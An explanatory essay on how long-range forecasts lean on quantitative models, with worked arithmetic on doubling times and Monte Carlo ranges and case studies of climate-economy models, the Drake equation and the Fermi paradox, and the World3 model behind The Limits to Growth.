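# Quantitative models as rhetorical support for long-range forecasts, from the Drake equation to AI 2027

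## How a forecasting model works and how it can be checked

A forecasting model is a set of rules, usually equations or a computer program, that turns assumptions about the present and about rates of change into a statement about the future. Weather services run such models every few hours, economists use them to forecast inflation, and epidemiologists use them to forecast the course of an outbreak. Weather forecasters see the outcome within days and correct the model accordingly. Long-range forecasts mostly lack this check. Astronomers use the Drake equation to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* used a simulation to estimate when superhuman AI would arrive. Neither model could be tested against a series of past outcomes of the same kind.

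Critics of such forecasts tend to complain that the model lends authority to a conclusion that came from its authors' guesses. Defenders answer that everyone who talks about the distant future is guessing, and that writing the guesses into an equation at least lets other people find the bad ones. Each side may be right about different models, and telling which is right about a given model takes some knowledge of how that model gets from its inputs to its answer.

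### From inputs to a date

A model has parameters and a structure. Parameters are the numbers someone must enter before the model can produce an answer, whether they come from measurement or guesswork. The structure is the rule for combining them, which sets which quantities are multiplied, which are added, and which feed back on others.

Suppose that some quantity must grow 1,000-fold before an event happens. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so 1,000-fold growth takes about ten of them. If each doubling takes four months, the event arrives in 40 months, and if each takes seven, in 70. In general:

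months until the event = doubling time × log₂(required growth)

Raising the target by a factor of 100, to 100,000-fold, adds about 6.6 doublings, or 26 more months at the faster pace and 46 more at the slower.

| Required growth | Four-month doublings | Seven-month doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 40 months | 70 months |
| 100,000-fold | 66 months | 116 months |

The date here is more sensitive to the guess about the doubling time than to the guess about the target, because it is proportional to the doubling time but depends only on the logarithm of the target. Setting the target wrong by a factor of two shifts the date by one doubling, or four to seven months. Using a doubling time of seven months when the true value is four shifts it by 30 months. The target matters as much only if it is uncertain by a factor of tens or hundreds, as it may well be for a loosely defined milestone.

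The formula's structure is also a guess. It assumes a constant doubling time, but growth could be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, say 10% less. Starting from four months, ten doublings would then take 26 months instead of 40, and raising the target 100-fold would add only seven more. The infinite series of doublings would take 40 months in total (4 ÷ 0.1), so any target, however high, would be reached within that time. People debating the right target could overlook that this choice of curve makes the target nearly irrelevant.

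Four months and 1,000-fold are point estimates, meaning single best guesses with no stated uncertainty, so they yield a single date. A Monte Carlo simulation instead gives each parameter a range and runs the model many times, each time drawing the parameters at random from their ranges. If every doubling time between four and seven months is equally likely, and so is every number of doublings between those the two targets require, half the runs reach the event by about month 72, and 80% reach it between months 53 and 95. The output is a distribution of dates. Its median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and its mode is the single most likely date. When a distribution has a long tail of late outcomes, the modal year can fall years before the median.

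A spread like this comes from the ranges and model structure that the author chose, though it looks like a measurement of uncertainty. If the author had allowed doubling times of three to five months, the whole distribution would have moved earlier without any new evidence.

### Four uses of a model

Authors use models in different ways. A model can generate a conclusion that nobody knew before running it. It can also check whether beliefs are consistent. Someone who expects an event within three years, but also believes that it requires a 1,000-fold increase and that doublings take seven months, must give up one of these beliefs, because ten doublings at that rate take almost six years. A model can also illustrate an idea. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, values the early climate-economy models as teaching devices that helped economists see how emissions,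 temperature and output are related. Finally, a model can merely decorate a forecast, when the author would have published the same conclusion whatever the result.

Rhetorical scaffolding is a model, equation or chart that makes a conclusion look derived when the conclusion does not depend on it. Unlike using a model to generate a conclusion or to illustrate one, scaffolding is a fault in itself. A model that generates its conclusion may still be a bad model, and an honest illustration becomes scaffolding once somebody presents it as the source of the conclusion. It is hard to prove that a model is scaffolding, because that requires showing what the author would have done if the output had been different.

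*Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (Saltelli, 2017) retells a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who worked on month-ahead weather forecasts for the US Army Air Corps in the Second World War. Statisticians in the unit found that the forecasts were no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop making them. As Arrow remembered it, the reply was that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

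### Why institutions reach for figures

In *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter offers an explanation for behaviour like the general's seemingly absurd reply. He argues that officials adopt quantitative methods more often because others distrust them than because they admire science, as is usually assumed. His longest case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, whose engineers had firm views about where canals and dams belonged and had always settled their plans through political negotiation. When public works expanded in the New Deal, critics and competitors challenged those plans, and the engineers began to pretend that they were purely a matter of calculation. Opponents held them to this claim in hearings and lawsuits, which forced them to replace their makeshift sums with formal ones. Before long, people cited cost-benefit analysis as a model of rational planning.

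The quarrel continued despite the figures. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how the Corps and the rival Bureau of Reclamation each produced cost-benefit analyses that suited its own mandate, flood control for the Corps and irrigation for the Bureau.

Porter sees more than bad faith in this. In an interview with Florin in *The Greatest Number*, he points out that experts whom the public trusts, as it long trusted doctors, can bend their rules and make exceptions, while accountants and public engineers often lacked the standing to do so. He also sees fairness in impersonal rules, because a welfare official who relies on a personal sense of need may favour people close at hand. Porter wrote about public agencies, but a forecaster with a startling claim about the distant future is in much the same position as the engineers.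 Outsiders doubt the forecaster's judgement, so the forecaster offers a calculation, which may or may not be sound.

### Pindyck on climate-economy models

Pindyck, an economist at MIT, makes the fullest case that a calculation can mislead more than it informs. He criticizes integrated assessment models, which combine a simple climate model with a model of the economy. Governments have used them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. William Nordhaus used one such model to arrive at $11 a tonne, while Nicholas Stern used another to arrive at policies that imply more than $200.

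Pindyck argues that most of that gap comes from one parameter, the discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. The rate matters so much because the benefits of cutting emissions lie decades away. A benefit of $100 in 50 years is worth about $9 today at 5% a year and about $61 at 1%. Once a reader has picked a rate, Pindyck writes, the model is "almost a distraction". Economists don't agree on a rate. A US government working group settled on 3%, a middle figure that all its members could accept, and got $33.

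Pindyck's second complaint is about the damage function, the equation that links warming to lost output. Nordhaus's model multiplies output by 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²), where T is the rise in temperature and π₁ and π₂ are parameters. Pindyck says that no theory or data support this form over one with a T³ term, yet the cubic version gives far higher losses at 5°C and above, and catastrophic warming matters most for policy.

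He argues that Monte Carlo simulation does not fix such a model, because nobody knows the right distributions for the parameters. He had shown earlier that three plausible distributions for temperature change, with identical means and variances, imply very different estimates of what avoiding the warming is worth. He concludes that nobody can learn anything from feeding random draws into an arbitrary function.

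That last step goes too far. Pindyck's own best finding, that the discount rate affects the results far more than the choice of model, comes from comparing the results different economists got when they ran their models with different rates. Even an arbitrary model can show which guess matters, though not whether the guess is right. Pindyck is also less hostile to models than his rhetoric suggests. He would ask experts for the probability of a few catastrophes, for instance a 20% chance of a 10% fall in output, work out the benefit of averting them, and divide by the emission cuts required. He concedes that this is itself a model, one simple enough for a reader to see that it relies on expert opinion.

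### Five checks

Modellers use sensitivity analysis to see how much a model's output moves when they change its inputs or assumptions. In *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) argue that this is not enough when a model is used in a public dispute. They propose "sensitivity auditing", which also examines unstated assumptions, the interests of the people involved, and whether the model answers the right question. The title comes from Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, in which a young man objects to a priest who is confusing him with Latin. The first of their seven rules is to look out for models used to confuse people in the same way. Another is to watch for modellers who understate the uncertainty of their inputs so that the output stays usable.

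During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, a larger group that included Porter and Ravetz published a manifesto in *Nature*, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020). They ask modellers to disclose their assumptions and ignorance in full, and say outright that they do not want an end to quantification. Five checks for long-range forecasts follow from this body of work.

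One check is to ask where each parameter came from. Saltelli and colleagues recommend NUSAP, a notation that records each number's unit, its spread, an expert assessment of its reliability and its "pedigree", a score for how the number was produced, from direct measurement of a large sample down to crude speculation. They describe a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines add 0.4 to 0.5 cases of childhood leukaemia a year to a national total of 110. Reviewers later identified 35 assumptions in the calculation and found that those with the most influence on the result had the weakest pedigree. The assumption at the top of the list was that power lines cause leukaemia at all. The ministry had asked for an estimate based on that assumption, so the estimate could not be evidence for it.

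The next check is to vary the inputs together and see how much the output changes. In the doubling example, the slower pace alone adds 30 months to the date and the higher target alone adds 26, but both together add 76, because each extra doubling also takes longer. An analyst who varies one input at a time misses this effect. When three of the manifesto's signatories varied all the uncertain parts of existing irrigation models at once, estimates of future irrigated land ranged more than fivefold. The econometrician Edward Leamer, whom Saltelli and colleagues quote, calls a conclusion sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of answers is narrow enough to be useful.

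Adding detail to a model does not protect it from a wrong assumption. The US Department of Energy used 286 linked sub-models to assess the nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain. They relied on the assumption that water seeped down through the rock at no more than 1 millimetre a year, until investigators found an isotope from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the repository. Saltelli reports that this finding implied a rate of about 3,000 millimetres a year.

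In a backcast, the modeller runs the model backwards from its start date and compares the result with the known past. This is the closest that most long-range forecasts can come to an experiment. With four-month doublings, the quantity in the example was 1,000 times smaller 40 months ago. With seven-month doublings it was about 52 times smaller, and even rough records can distinguish the two. The accelerating curve is harder to judge because it makes the quantity about 96 times smaller, within a factor of two of the seven-month curve, even though it reaches the event at month 26 rather than month 70. Failing a backcast is therefore strong evidence against a model, but passing one may be only weak evidence for it, especially if the author had many parameters to adjust. For example, before 2008 banks priced bundles of mortgages with a formula whose key correlation came from a short period of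 rising house prices. The formula fit that period well but no longer predicted accurately once prices fell.

The headline claim, which is the date, number or sentence by which the public knows a forecast, needs to be checked separately against the model's output. British epidemiologists projected 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 if the government took no action. Saltelli and colleagues note that the modellers' own analysis gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000 from varying only one parameter. Press reports of specialists' numbers tend to leave out such caveats. The headline can also mislead when the forecast is a probability distribution, because an author can truthfully announce either the median or the modal year, and most readers will take either one as the predicted date.

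The remaining check is whether the author held the conclusion before building the model. Pindyck raises this worry about the discount rate, because an economist who already favours strict climate policy can choose a low rate, defend it respectably, and get the high carbon price that strict policy needs. Holding a view first isn't wrong in itself, since scientists usually have a hypothesis before they have a test. It is more useful to check whether the author published runs that went against the conclusion, and whether the conclusion changed when somebody corrected the model. A conclusion that didn't change may still be true, but a reader should then treat it as the author's judgement and not count the model as additional evidence.

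## The Drake equation and the number of civilisations in the galaxy

The Drake equation multiplies seven factors to estimate how many civilisations in our galaxy emit signals that people on Earth could detect. It estimates the present rather than the future, but as with a long-range forecast, nobody can check its answer. Astronomers have measured only two or three of the factors, and reasonable guesses for the rest can give estimates ranging from millions of civilisations to only ours.

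### An agenda for Green Bank

In the spring of 1960 Frank Drake, an astronomer at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia, pointed a radio telescope at two nearby stars and listened for artificial signals. He found none, but the search got so much press attention that the National Academy of Sciences asked him to convene a meeting on whether such searches could succeed. He invited the 12 people he knew to be interested, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the chemist Melvin Calvin.

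In *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, an interview with his daughter Nadia, Frank Drake recalls wanting a subject for each session of the meeting. He listed the factors that determine the number of detectable civilisations, and noticed that multiplying them together gave that number. He wrote the equation on a blackboard on 1 November 1961. According to a plaque at the observatory, whose text Astronomy Notes reproduces, he proposed it "as the agenda for the meeting".

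N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

| Factor | Meaning | Guess in 1961 | Knowledge today |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Stars formed in the galaxy each year | 1 | Measured, about 1 to 10 |
| fp | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.2 to 0.5 | Measured, close to 1 |
| ne | Habitable planets per star with planets | 1 to 5 | Partly measured |
| fl | Fraction of habitable planets where life begins | 1 | Guess |
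| fi | Fraction of living planets that produce intelligence | 1 | Guess |
| fc | Fraction of those whose technology is detectable | 0.1 to 0.2 | Guess |
| L | Years for which a civilisation stays detectable | 1,000 to 100 million | Guess |

The product of the first six factors is the number of detectable civilisations that appear each year. Multiplying this rate by L gives the number present at any one time, just as a firm that hires ten people a year and keeps each for five years has about 50 employees. The calculation assumes a steady state, in which civilisations appear and fall silent at the same rate.

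Nadia Drake (2014) points out in *How My Dad's Equation Sparked the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that in 1961 astronomers had a reasonable value only for R, the rate of star formation. They had never seen a planet outside the solar system. Telescopes have since shown that practically every star has planets, and she cites an estimate that around 20% of Sun-like stars have at least one habitable planet of Earth's size. Even R depends on how it is calculated. Nautilus' *What Are the Odds of Alien Contact* puts it near 1 based on the current rate of star formation, and near 10 based on the number of stars in the galaxy divided by the galaxy's age.

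Accounts of the meeting agree on the conclusion but differ on the individual guesses. Drake remembers estimating that half of all stars had planets, while the SETI Institute's *Drake Equation* reports that the participants thought nearly all did. With the guesses in the table, the first six factors multiply to between 0.02 and 0.5 new civilisations a year, a 25-fold range. The guesses for L differ by a factor of 100,000. The participants treated the yearly rate as roughly one, which makes N equal to L, so their conclusion that the galaxy holds between 1,000 and 100 million civilisations just restates their two guesses for L.

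### Crowded and empty galaxies

The science writer Michael Shermer, in *Are We Alone in the Cosmos?*, shows how modest changes to the factors compound. He assumes that ten new stars form each year, half of them have planets, each of the next four factors is 0.2 and civilisations last 50,000 years, which gives 400 civilisations. Changing each 0.2 to 0.8 would multiply the total by 256, to about 100,000, and there is no evidence that 0.8 is less reasonable than 0.2.

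More extreme inputs are easy to find in print. Advocates of the "rare Earth" hypothesis, who think that planets like ours require an unlikely combination of circumstances, would allow about one planet with life for every 100,000 stars. The biologist Ernst Mayr pointed out that only one of Earth's billions of species became intelligent, which suggests one in a billion for fi. If civilisations also last only 304 years, the average for 28 human civilisations since Rome, N is about one in a trillion. But with life on 13% of suitable planets, intelligence on all of those, and lifetimes of a billion years, N is over 15 million.

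Some of these inputs do not measure what the factor requires. Mayr's argument counts species, but fi is a fraction of planets, and intelligence did arise on Earth. Pascal Lee, a planetary scientist at the SETI Institute, divides the million years since *Homo erectus* by the 4.6 billion years since Earth formed, and gets an fi of 0.0002. That is the share of Earth's history in which such a species has existed, not the share of planets with life that ever produce one. Lee also assumes that a civilisation lasts 10,000 years, which he considers generous, and according to Centauri Dreams' *Galactic Civilizations* (2023) he arrives at an N of one, which is humanity.

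### Sagan's million and Drake's ten thousand

The best-known single estimate is Sagan's "around a million technical civilizations in our Galaxy alone". His essay in the magazine *Cosmic Search* gives this figure just after warning that such estimates are "little better than guesses". Shermer later lists the million, without a range, among other estimates, including another writer's 4,000.

The origin of the estimate of a million civilisations shows how much a range would have mattered. *Uncertainty in Estimates of the Number of Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, by the Stanford physicist Peter Sturrock (1980), traces it to a 1966 book by Sagan and the astronomer Iosif Shklovskii. Sagan gave civilisations a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and a 99% chance of lasting a hundred, and used the average, about 10 million years. He multiplied this by the rate his other factors implied, one new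 civilisation every ten years, to get a million.

The 1% can mean two things. If one civilisation in every hundred lasts a billion years, the galaxy holds about a million at once. But it could also mean there is a 1% chance that all civilisations last that long and a 99% chance that none do. The galaxy then holds either 100 million civilisations or only ten. The average is still a million, but neither outcome is close to it. Sturrock thought the average was appropriate for an expected value, but recommended keeping the two cases separate when estimating the probability that the galaxy is nearly empty.

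Drake's own figure was 10,000, and it is harder to trace. In the interview he made the same point as Sagan about averages. If 99% of civilisations are detectable for 70 years and 1% broadcast for a billion, the average L is 10 million years. He found it "intuitively offensive" that one invented outlier should dominate the result, so he proposed the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of outliers, and said that this gives 10,000 years. With his figures it gives about 83. The factor values he listed for the same interview don't give 10,000 civilisations either. Ten stars a year, 80% of them with planets, three habitable planets each, and 1 for the next three factors make 24 new civilisations a year, so an L of 10,000 implies an N of 240,000.

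Drake offered 10,000 only as the number he usually gave as plausible, and nothing suggests that he meant to mislead. The number came from his own judgement rather than from the equation, so anyone who repeats it as the equation's output is using the equation as rhetorical support.

Sturrock also took an early step towards a better method by replacing each single value with a distribution based on four published sets of estimates. Combining these distributions gave him about 70% confidence that N lay between 10,000 and 100 million, and 95% that it lay between 100 and 10 billion. L accounted for 80% of the variance. He considered even these ranges too narrow, because the four sets drew on the same data and the later authors had probably read the earlier ones.

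### *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" Even if each star had only a small chance of hosting intelligent life, the galaxy has so many stars that it should be full of civilisations, yet nobody has seen one. People have explained this puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, by supposing that civilisations hide or destroy themselves. These explanations work only if almost every civilisation behaves the same way.

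Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox needs no explanation. In their view, it arises because people put point estimates into the Drake equation, treating unknown quantities as known.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with an invented example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around a star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2, so the natural point estimate is 0.1. Multiplying nine of these estimates gives a chance of one in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that there are none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

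Now suppose that each of the nine values is known only to lie within a range. In the paper's Monte Carlo simulation over these ranges, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations, but much of it comes from a few draws in which most of the factors are high. The median draw gives about nine civilisations, roughly a quarter of draws give an expected number below one, and the largest possible value is about 51,000. Point estimates therefore understate the probability of an empty galaxy by a factor of more than 10⁴².

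They then applied the idea to the real equation in two ways. First, they collected dozens of published estimates, which put N anywhere from 0.0003 to 100 million, and separated each into its factors. They built new estimates by drawing one published value at random for each factor. The mean of these was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but N was below one in 30% of the combinations, which they treat as our being alone in the galaxy. In 10%, N was so small that we would expect to be alone in the observable universe.

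For the second version, they set the ranges themselves. They made five of the factors and L "log-uniform", meaning that a value is equally likely to fall in any tenfold step of its range. L, for example, runs from 100 years to 10 billion, so it is as likely to fall between 100 and 1,000 years as between 1 billion and 10 billion.

They treated the origin of life differently, with the formula

fl = 1 − e^(−λVt)

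Here λ is the rate at which life begins per unit of volume and time in a suitable chemical mixture, V is the volume of that mixture on a planet and t is the time available. The product λVt is the expected number of times life begins on one planet. If it is well above one, nearly every planet has life, and if it is tiny, fl is about equal to it.

The paper centres λVt on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Chance assembly could make the uncertainty this wide. Suppose life needed a chain of particular units, with four possibilities at each position. A chain of 50 units would have about one chance in 10³⁰ of forming in a single random attempt, and a chain of 100 about one in 10⁶⁰. Chemists do not know how long the first chain had to be, how many different chains would have worked, or whether some process made the right ones more likely. The paper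 makes a similar point about protein folding, and puts the total uncertainty at 200 orders of magnitude or more.

With these ranges, the mean is 27 million civilisations and the median is 0.32. The probability that we are alone is 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. The mean can be this high even with a large chance that there are no other civilisations. For example, if a coin toss decided between an empty galaxy and one with 54 million civilisations, the mean would also be 27 million.

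Sandberg and his co-authors stress that they have measured nothing and do not claim we are alone. They also asked how much the failure to detect other civilisations should change these probabilities. Finding no signals from about 1,000 nearby stars raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy only from 52% to 53%. If one accepts that some civilisation would have settled the whole galaxy by now, the fact that none has raises the chance to 99.6%.

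The silence also makes low values of every factor more likely, but it has the largest effect on the most uncertain one. In the paper's model that factor is fl, whose median falls by at least a factor of seven and in one case by 37 orders of magnitude, while the median of L at most halves. The silence is therefore mainly evidence that life seldom starts, and only very weak evidence that civilisations like ours soon die out, so the more careful model removed a reason for alarm. According to the paper, this result fails if the uncertainty about the early factors is less than about seven orders of magnitude.

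### Objections to the distributions

The chief published objection is that the result came from the choice of distribution for fl, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. Sandberg and colleagues partly grant this. When they set every other factor to its most optimistic published value, the chance of being alone in the galaxy was still 41%. That figure follows almost entirely from the assumed distribution, which is centred on one origin of life per planet with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, and so puts 42% of its probability below one origin per ten billion planets.

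One critic rebuilt the simulation and gave fl the same kind of distribution as the other factors, over a range taken from published estimates. The chance that we are alone in the galaxy hardly changed, but the chance that we are alone in the observable universe fell almost to zero. The critic then set the range for fl to 0.01 to 1, citing life's early appearance on Earth, and also changed several other factors.

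| Inputs | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| The authors' own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Only fl uncertain, other factors optimistic | 41% | 32% |
| Critic: fl treated like the other factors | 50% | 0.004% |
| Critic: preferred ranges | 6% | about 0% |

The original model gave 52% and 38%, but the critic's version of it gave 47% and 26%, so the figures in the last two rows may be inexact.

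Another objection is that greater uncertainty about the equation's fractions mostly adds very low values, because a fraction can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small. Even the discovery of a new chemical route to life, which ought to make life more likely, could lower the estimate if it widened the range. The critic also checked six of the lowest published values in the sample and found that four did not match their sources. These mismatches weaken the 10% figure more than the other results, because that figure depends on a few very low estimates.

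The main disagreement is over how much we can infer from life's early start on Earth. The critic relies on a calculation that puts fl above 0.13 with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes at the outset that every value of fl between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which all but excludes tiny values before any evidence is considered. Another objection is that there may be a selection effect. Intelligence may need billions of years to evolve, in which case observers will mostly find themselves on planets where life began early, however rare such planets are.

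The paper has the stronger argument in this exchange on the main question. Reviving the paradox would require showing that fl cannot be extremely small, and one inhabited planet is not enough evidence for that. The paper's figures of 52% and 38%, however, mostly reflect how wide a range it assumes for one unknown, and should not be treated as findings about the galaxy.

### Crichton's charge and the defence

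In his Caltech lecture *Aliens Cause Global Warming*, the novelist Michael Crichton (2003) argued that belief in extraterrestrials had prepared the way for belief in global warming. His first example was the Drake equation, which he called meaningless because nobody can know its terms and guesses can make it yield anything from zero to billions. He concluded that the search for extraterrestrials is a kind of religion. Crooked Timber's reply, *Science and pseudoscience*, called the lecture specious, mainly for its leap from aliens to the climate.

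Crichton was right that nobody can use the equation to find out how many civilisations there are. Scientists sympathetic to the search had made similar complaints. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick, whom Sandberg and colleagues quote, doubted that any other equation in science had produced answers eight orders of magnitude apart, and thought each author brought his own prejudices to it.

He was wrong, however, that none of the terms can be known. Astronomers had a value for R in 1961 and have since measured fp. A formula with unknown terms is not meaningless either, since it can still serve as a consistency check. Suppose someone thinks that the galaxy holds a million civilisations and that each lasts 1,000 years. Then 1,000 new ones must appear every year, but only about ten stars form in a year, so the two beliefs conflict whatever one guesses about biology.

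Defenders make a more modest claim than the one Crichton attacked. The astronomer Jill Tarter, also quoted by Sandberg and colleagues, called the equation "a wonderful way to organize our ignorance". The MIT astrophysicist Sara Seager told Nadia Drake that the equation is a way to frame the problem and that nobody is going to solve it. Seager's own version estimates the number of planets on which telescopes might detect gases that living things produce. It replaces the hardest factors with ones that depend partly on the telescope, such as how many stars it can observe.

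Frank Drake used the equation to plan searches. If 10,000 of the galaxy's 100 billion stars have detectable civilisations, or one in 10 million, a realistic search must cover about 10 million stars. This advice is only as reliable as the estimate of 10,000. With Sagan's estimate of a million civilisations, a search of 100,000 stars would be enough. Crichton's criticism applies here because a guess about N is being used to specify equipment.

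In 2016, Adam Frank and Woodruff Sullivan avoided the guesses by dropping L and asking how unlikely a technological species would have to be, on any one habitable planet, for ours to be the only one that has ever existed. They calculated a chance of about one in 60 billion for this galaxy and 2.5 in 10²⁴ for the observable universe, using almost entirely measured factors. Whether the true chance is likely to be that low is again a matter of opinion. Frank and Sullivan thought this extremely improbable, but the distribution that Sandberg and his co-authors chose for fl gives about a 32% chance that fl is below the smaller limit.

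The most substantial recent proposal, made by Robert Stern and Taras Gerya in 2024, also concerns the unmeasured part of the equation. It adds two factors: the fraction of habitable planets with both large continents and oceans, and the fraction of those on which plate tectonics has operated for at least 500 million years. Stern and Gerya think active, communicative civilisations need both conditions. They estimate that the product of the two fractions is less than 0.002 and may be less than 0.00003, which would cut Drake's 10,000 civilisations to at most 20, and perhaps to fewer than one.

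Drake usually answered such suggestions by saying that the existing factors already contain the proposed ones, and fi could absorb both of these. Each added fraction can only lower N, so in practice an author who lists more requirements will find fewer civilisations unless they raise the older factors to compensate.

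## World3 and The Limits to Growth

World3 is a computer model of the world's population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. A team at MIT used it to argue that growth in population and industry would end within a century, probably in a sudden collapse. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) presented this argument to the general public without the equations and has sold about 10 million copies. Unlike the factors in the Drake equation, nearly every quantity in World3 affects the others, so nobody can work out the result by hand.

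The method came from Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had worked on automatic control and early computers. In 1970 he attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal group of about 70 scientists, industrialists and officials worried about global problems. He sketched a model of the world on the flight home and had a working version, World2, within weeks. He published it in *World Dynamics* in 1971. His former student Dennis Meadows led the team that built the larger World3 for the Club, and critics often treated the two models as one.

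### Stocks, flows and delays

Forrester's method treats the world as a set of tanks joined by pipes. Each tank is a stock, such as the number of people or the amount of industrial capital, meaning factories and machines. Births and investment flow in, while deaths and wear flow out. At each step the program updates every stock by the same rule:

new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow)

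World3 then uses the new levels to calculate the next flows. A larger population has more children, and more factories can build more factories. These are positive feedback loops, and on their own they produce exponential growth. Negative feedback loops limit this growth. If the population outgrows the food supply, for instance, food per person falls and more people die.

*Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), an *American Scientist* column based on a line-by-line rewrite of World3, counts 12 equations for stocks and 21 for flows among a total of about 150. Most of the complexity lies in the remaining equations, which link one part of the model to another. To calculate life expectancy, for example, the program multiplies the effects of health services, food, pollution and crowding, and keeps the result between 20 and 80 years. Adding the effects instead could give very different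 results, and neither choice is obviously right. The model also needs more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values.

Some of these numbers were guesses. The team had almost no global data on how pollution shortens lives, but thought that ignoring the effect would be a worse error than guessing its size. They tried several curves, found that the choice made little difference to the model's overall behaviour, and used one they considered conservative. In that curve, life expectancy hardly changes when pollution reaches ten times its then-current level, but falls greatly at a hundred times.

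Delays turn growth into collapse. Children take about 15 years to reach childbearing age, so a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after the average family has shrunk to two children. Some carcinogens take 20 years to cause illness, so by the time people notice the harm, they have already released the pollution that will cause another 20 years of it. These delays would hardly matter if growth were slow, just as a driver's reaction time hardly matters at walking pace. When growth is fast, population and industry can overshoot the level the planet can support. Overshoot can also lower that level, as when goats overgraze a pasture and the soil washes away.

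### The standard run

The team's baseline scenario, the "standard run", assumes that people will keep behaving as they did between 1900 and 1970. Over those years the simulated population grows from 1.6 billion to 3.5 billion, and industrial output, food and services per person all rise. In 1970 about 95% of the non-renewable resources remain, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use.

The rate of use does not stay the same, however. If it grows by 4% a year, a supply that would last 250 years at a constant rate lasts only about 60:

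years until exhaustion = ln(1 + growth rate × years of supply) ÷ growth rate

Industry runs into trouble well before resources run out, because the remaining ores are poorer and harder to reach. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) describes how World3 represents this. Extraction takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half the resources are gone. The share then rises steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter of the resources are left.

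An example with otherwise invented numbers shows why this makes industry shrink. Suppose a country has 100 factories, five of which wear out each year, and every ten factories that make goods can also build one new factory a year. While extraction occupies five factories, the other 95 build nine or ten new ones a year, and industry grows. Once extraction occupies 60, the other 40 build only four a year, fewer than the five that wear out, so industry shrinks from then on.

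In the standard run, the decline of industry deprives farms of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, and hospitals of equipment. The population keeps rising for a while because of the delays, and then hunger and poor health care push up the death rate. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) reproduced the run, and the population peaked at about 7 billion and began to fall around 2040. The team behind the book deliberately left the vertical scales off its graphs and kept the time axis vague, to draw attention to the shape of the curves.

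### What the other scenarios changed

The team doubled the resources in World3 in case they had underestimated them. Industry in the model then grew for longer but collapsed because of pollution. The team then added one technical remedy after another, most starting in 1975.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource shortage |
| Resources doubled | Pollution |
| Recycling also cuts new resources per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
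| Pollution per unit of output also falls to a quarter | Food shortage |
| Crop yields also double | Pollution |
| Perfect birth control in place of higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| All of these together | Soil erosion, resource shortage and pollution, before 2100 |

Only deliberate limits on growth avoided a collapse. When the team fixed the population but let industry grow, resources ran out. When they fixed both and changed nothing else, living standards held steady for a time, then declined as resources became scarce. A stable world required both limits, plus recycling, pollution control, longer-lasting machines, better care of the soil and a shift from goods to services. Average income in that run was about half the American level of the time. The team then tried a less strict version, in which couples chose to have two children and births did not have to equal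 deaths. If these policies started in 2000 instead of 1975, the world used as many resources during the 25-year delay as it would otherwise have used in 125 years.

In World3, each technical remedy is a one-off improvement, while industry grows exponentially. This modelling choice largely decides the outcome, as the formula above shows. Two doublings of output cancel a fourfold cut in pollution per unit of output, which happens in the run with higher crop yields. The following figures assume that industrial output grows by 4% a year and leave out the rest of World3.

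| Assumption about resources | Years until exhaustion |
|---|---|
| 250-year supply | 60 |
| Supply doubled | 76 |
| Supply doubled, and use per unit of output cut once to a quarter | 110 |
| Original supply, with use per unit of output falling 3% every year | 125 |

A steady improvement of 3% a year makes the supply last longer than doubling it and cutting use to a quarter would together. If the improvement matched the growth of output, the supply would last the full 250 years. The finding that technology cannot prevent collapse therefore depends on treating technology as a series of one-time changes.

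Meadows and colleagues treated it this way partly because they did not think contraceptives, high-yield grain and oil rigs could sensibly form a single technology variable, since each affects a different part of the model. They also pointed out that improvements become more expensive as they approach a limit. At a sugar-processing plant, removing all the organic waste from the water would cost 100 times as much as removing 30% of it. That is a good argument against assuming that pollution per unit of output can fall by 3% a year forever, but it doesn't show that progress will stop after one fourfold cut. Three members of the team revised the model in 1992 so that technology responded to problems as they arose, and reported that their main conclusions still held.

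### The caveat and the headline claim

Before showing any graphs, Meadows and colleagues explain what kind of prediction they are making. Their example is a ball thrown into the air, which anyone can predict will slow down, stop and fall without knowing how high it will go. They wanted to know in the same way whether the world would level off, oscillate or collapse. They call this prediction "only in the most limited sense of the word" and add that the graphs do not give exact values for any particular year.

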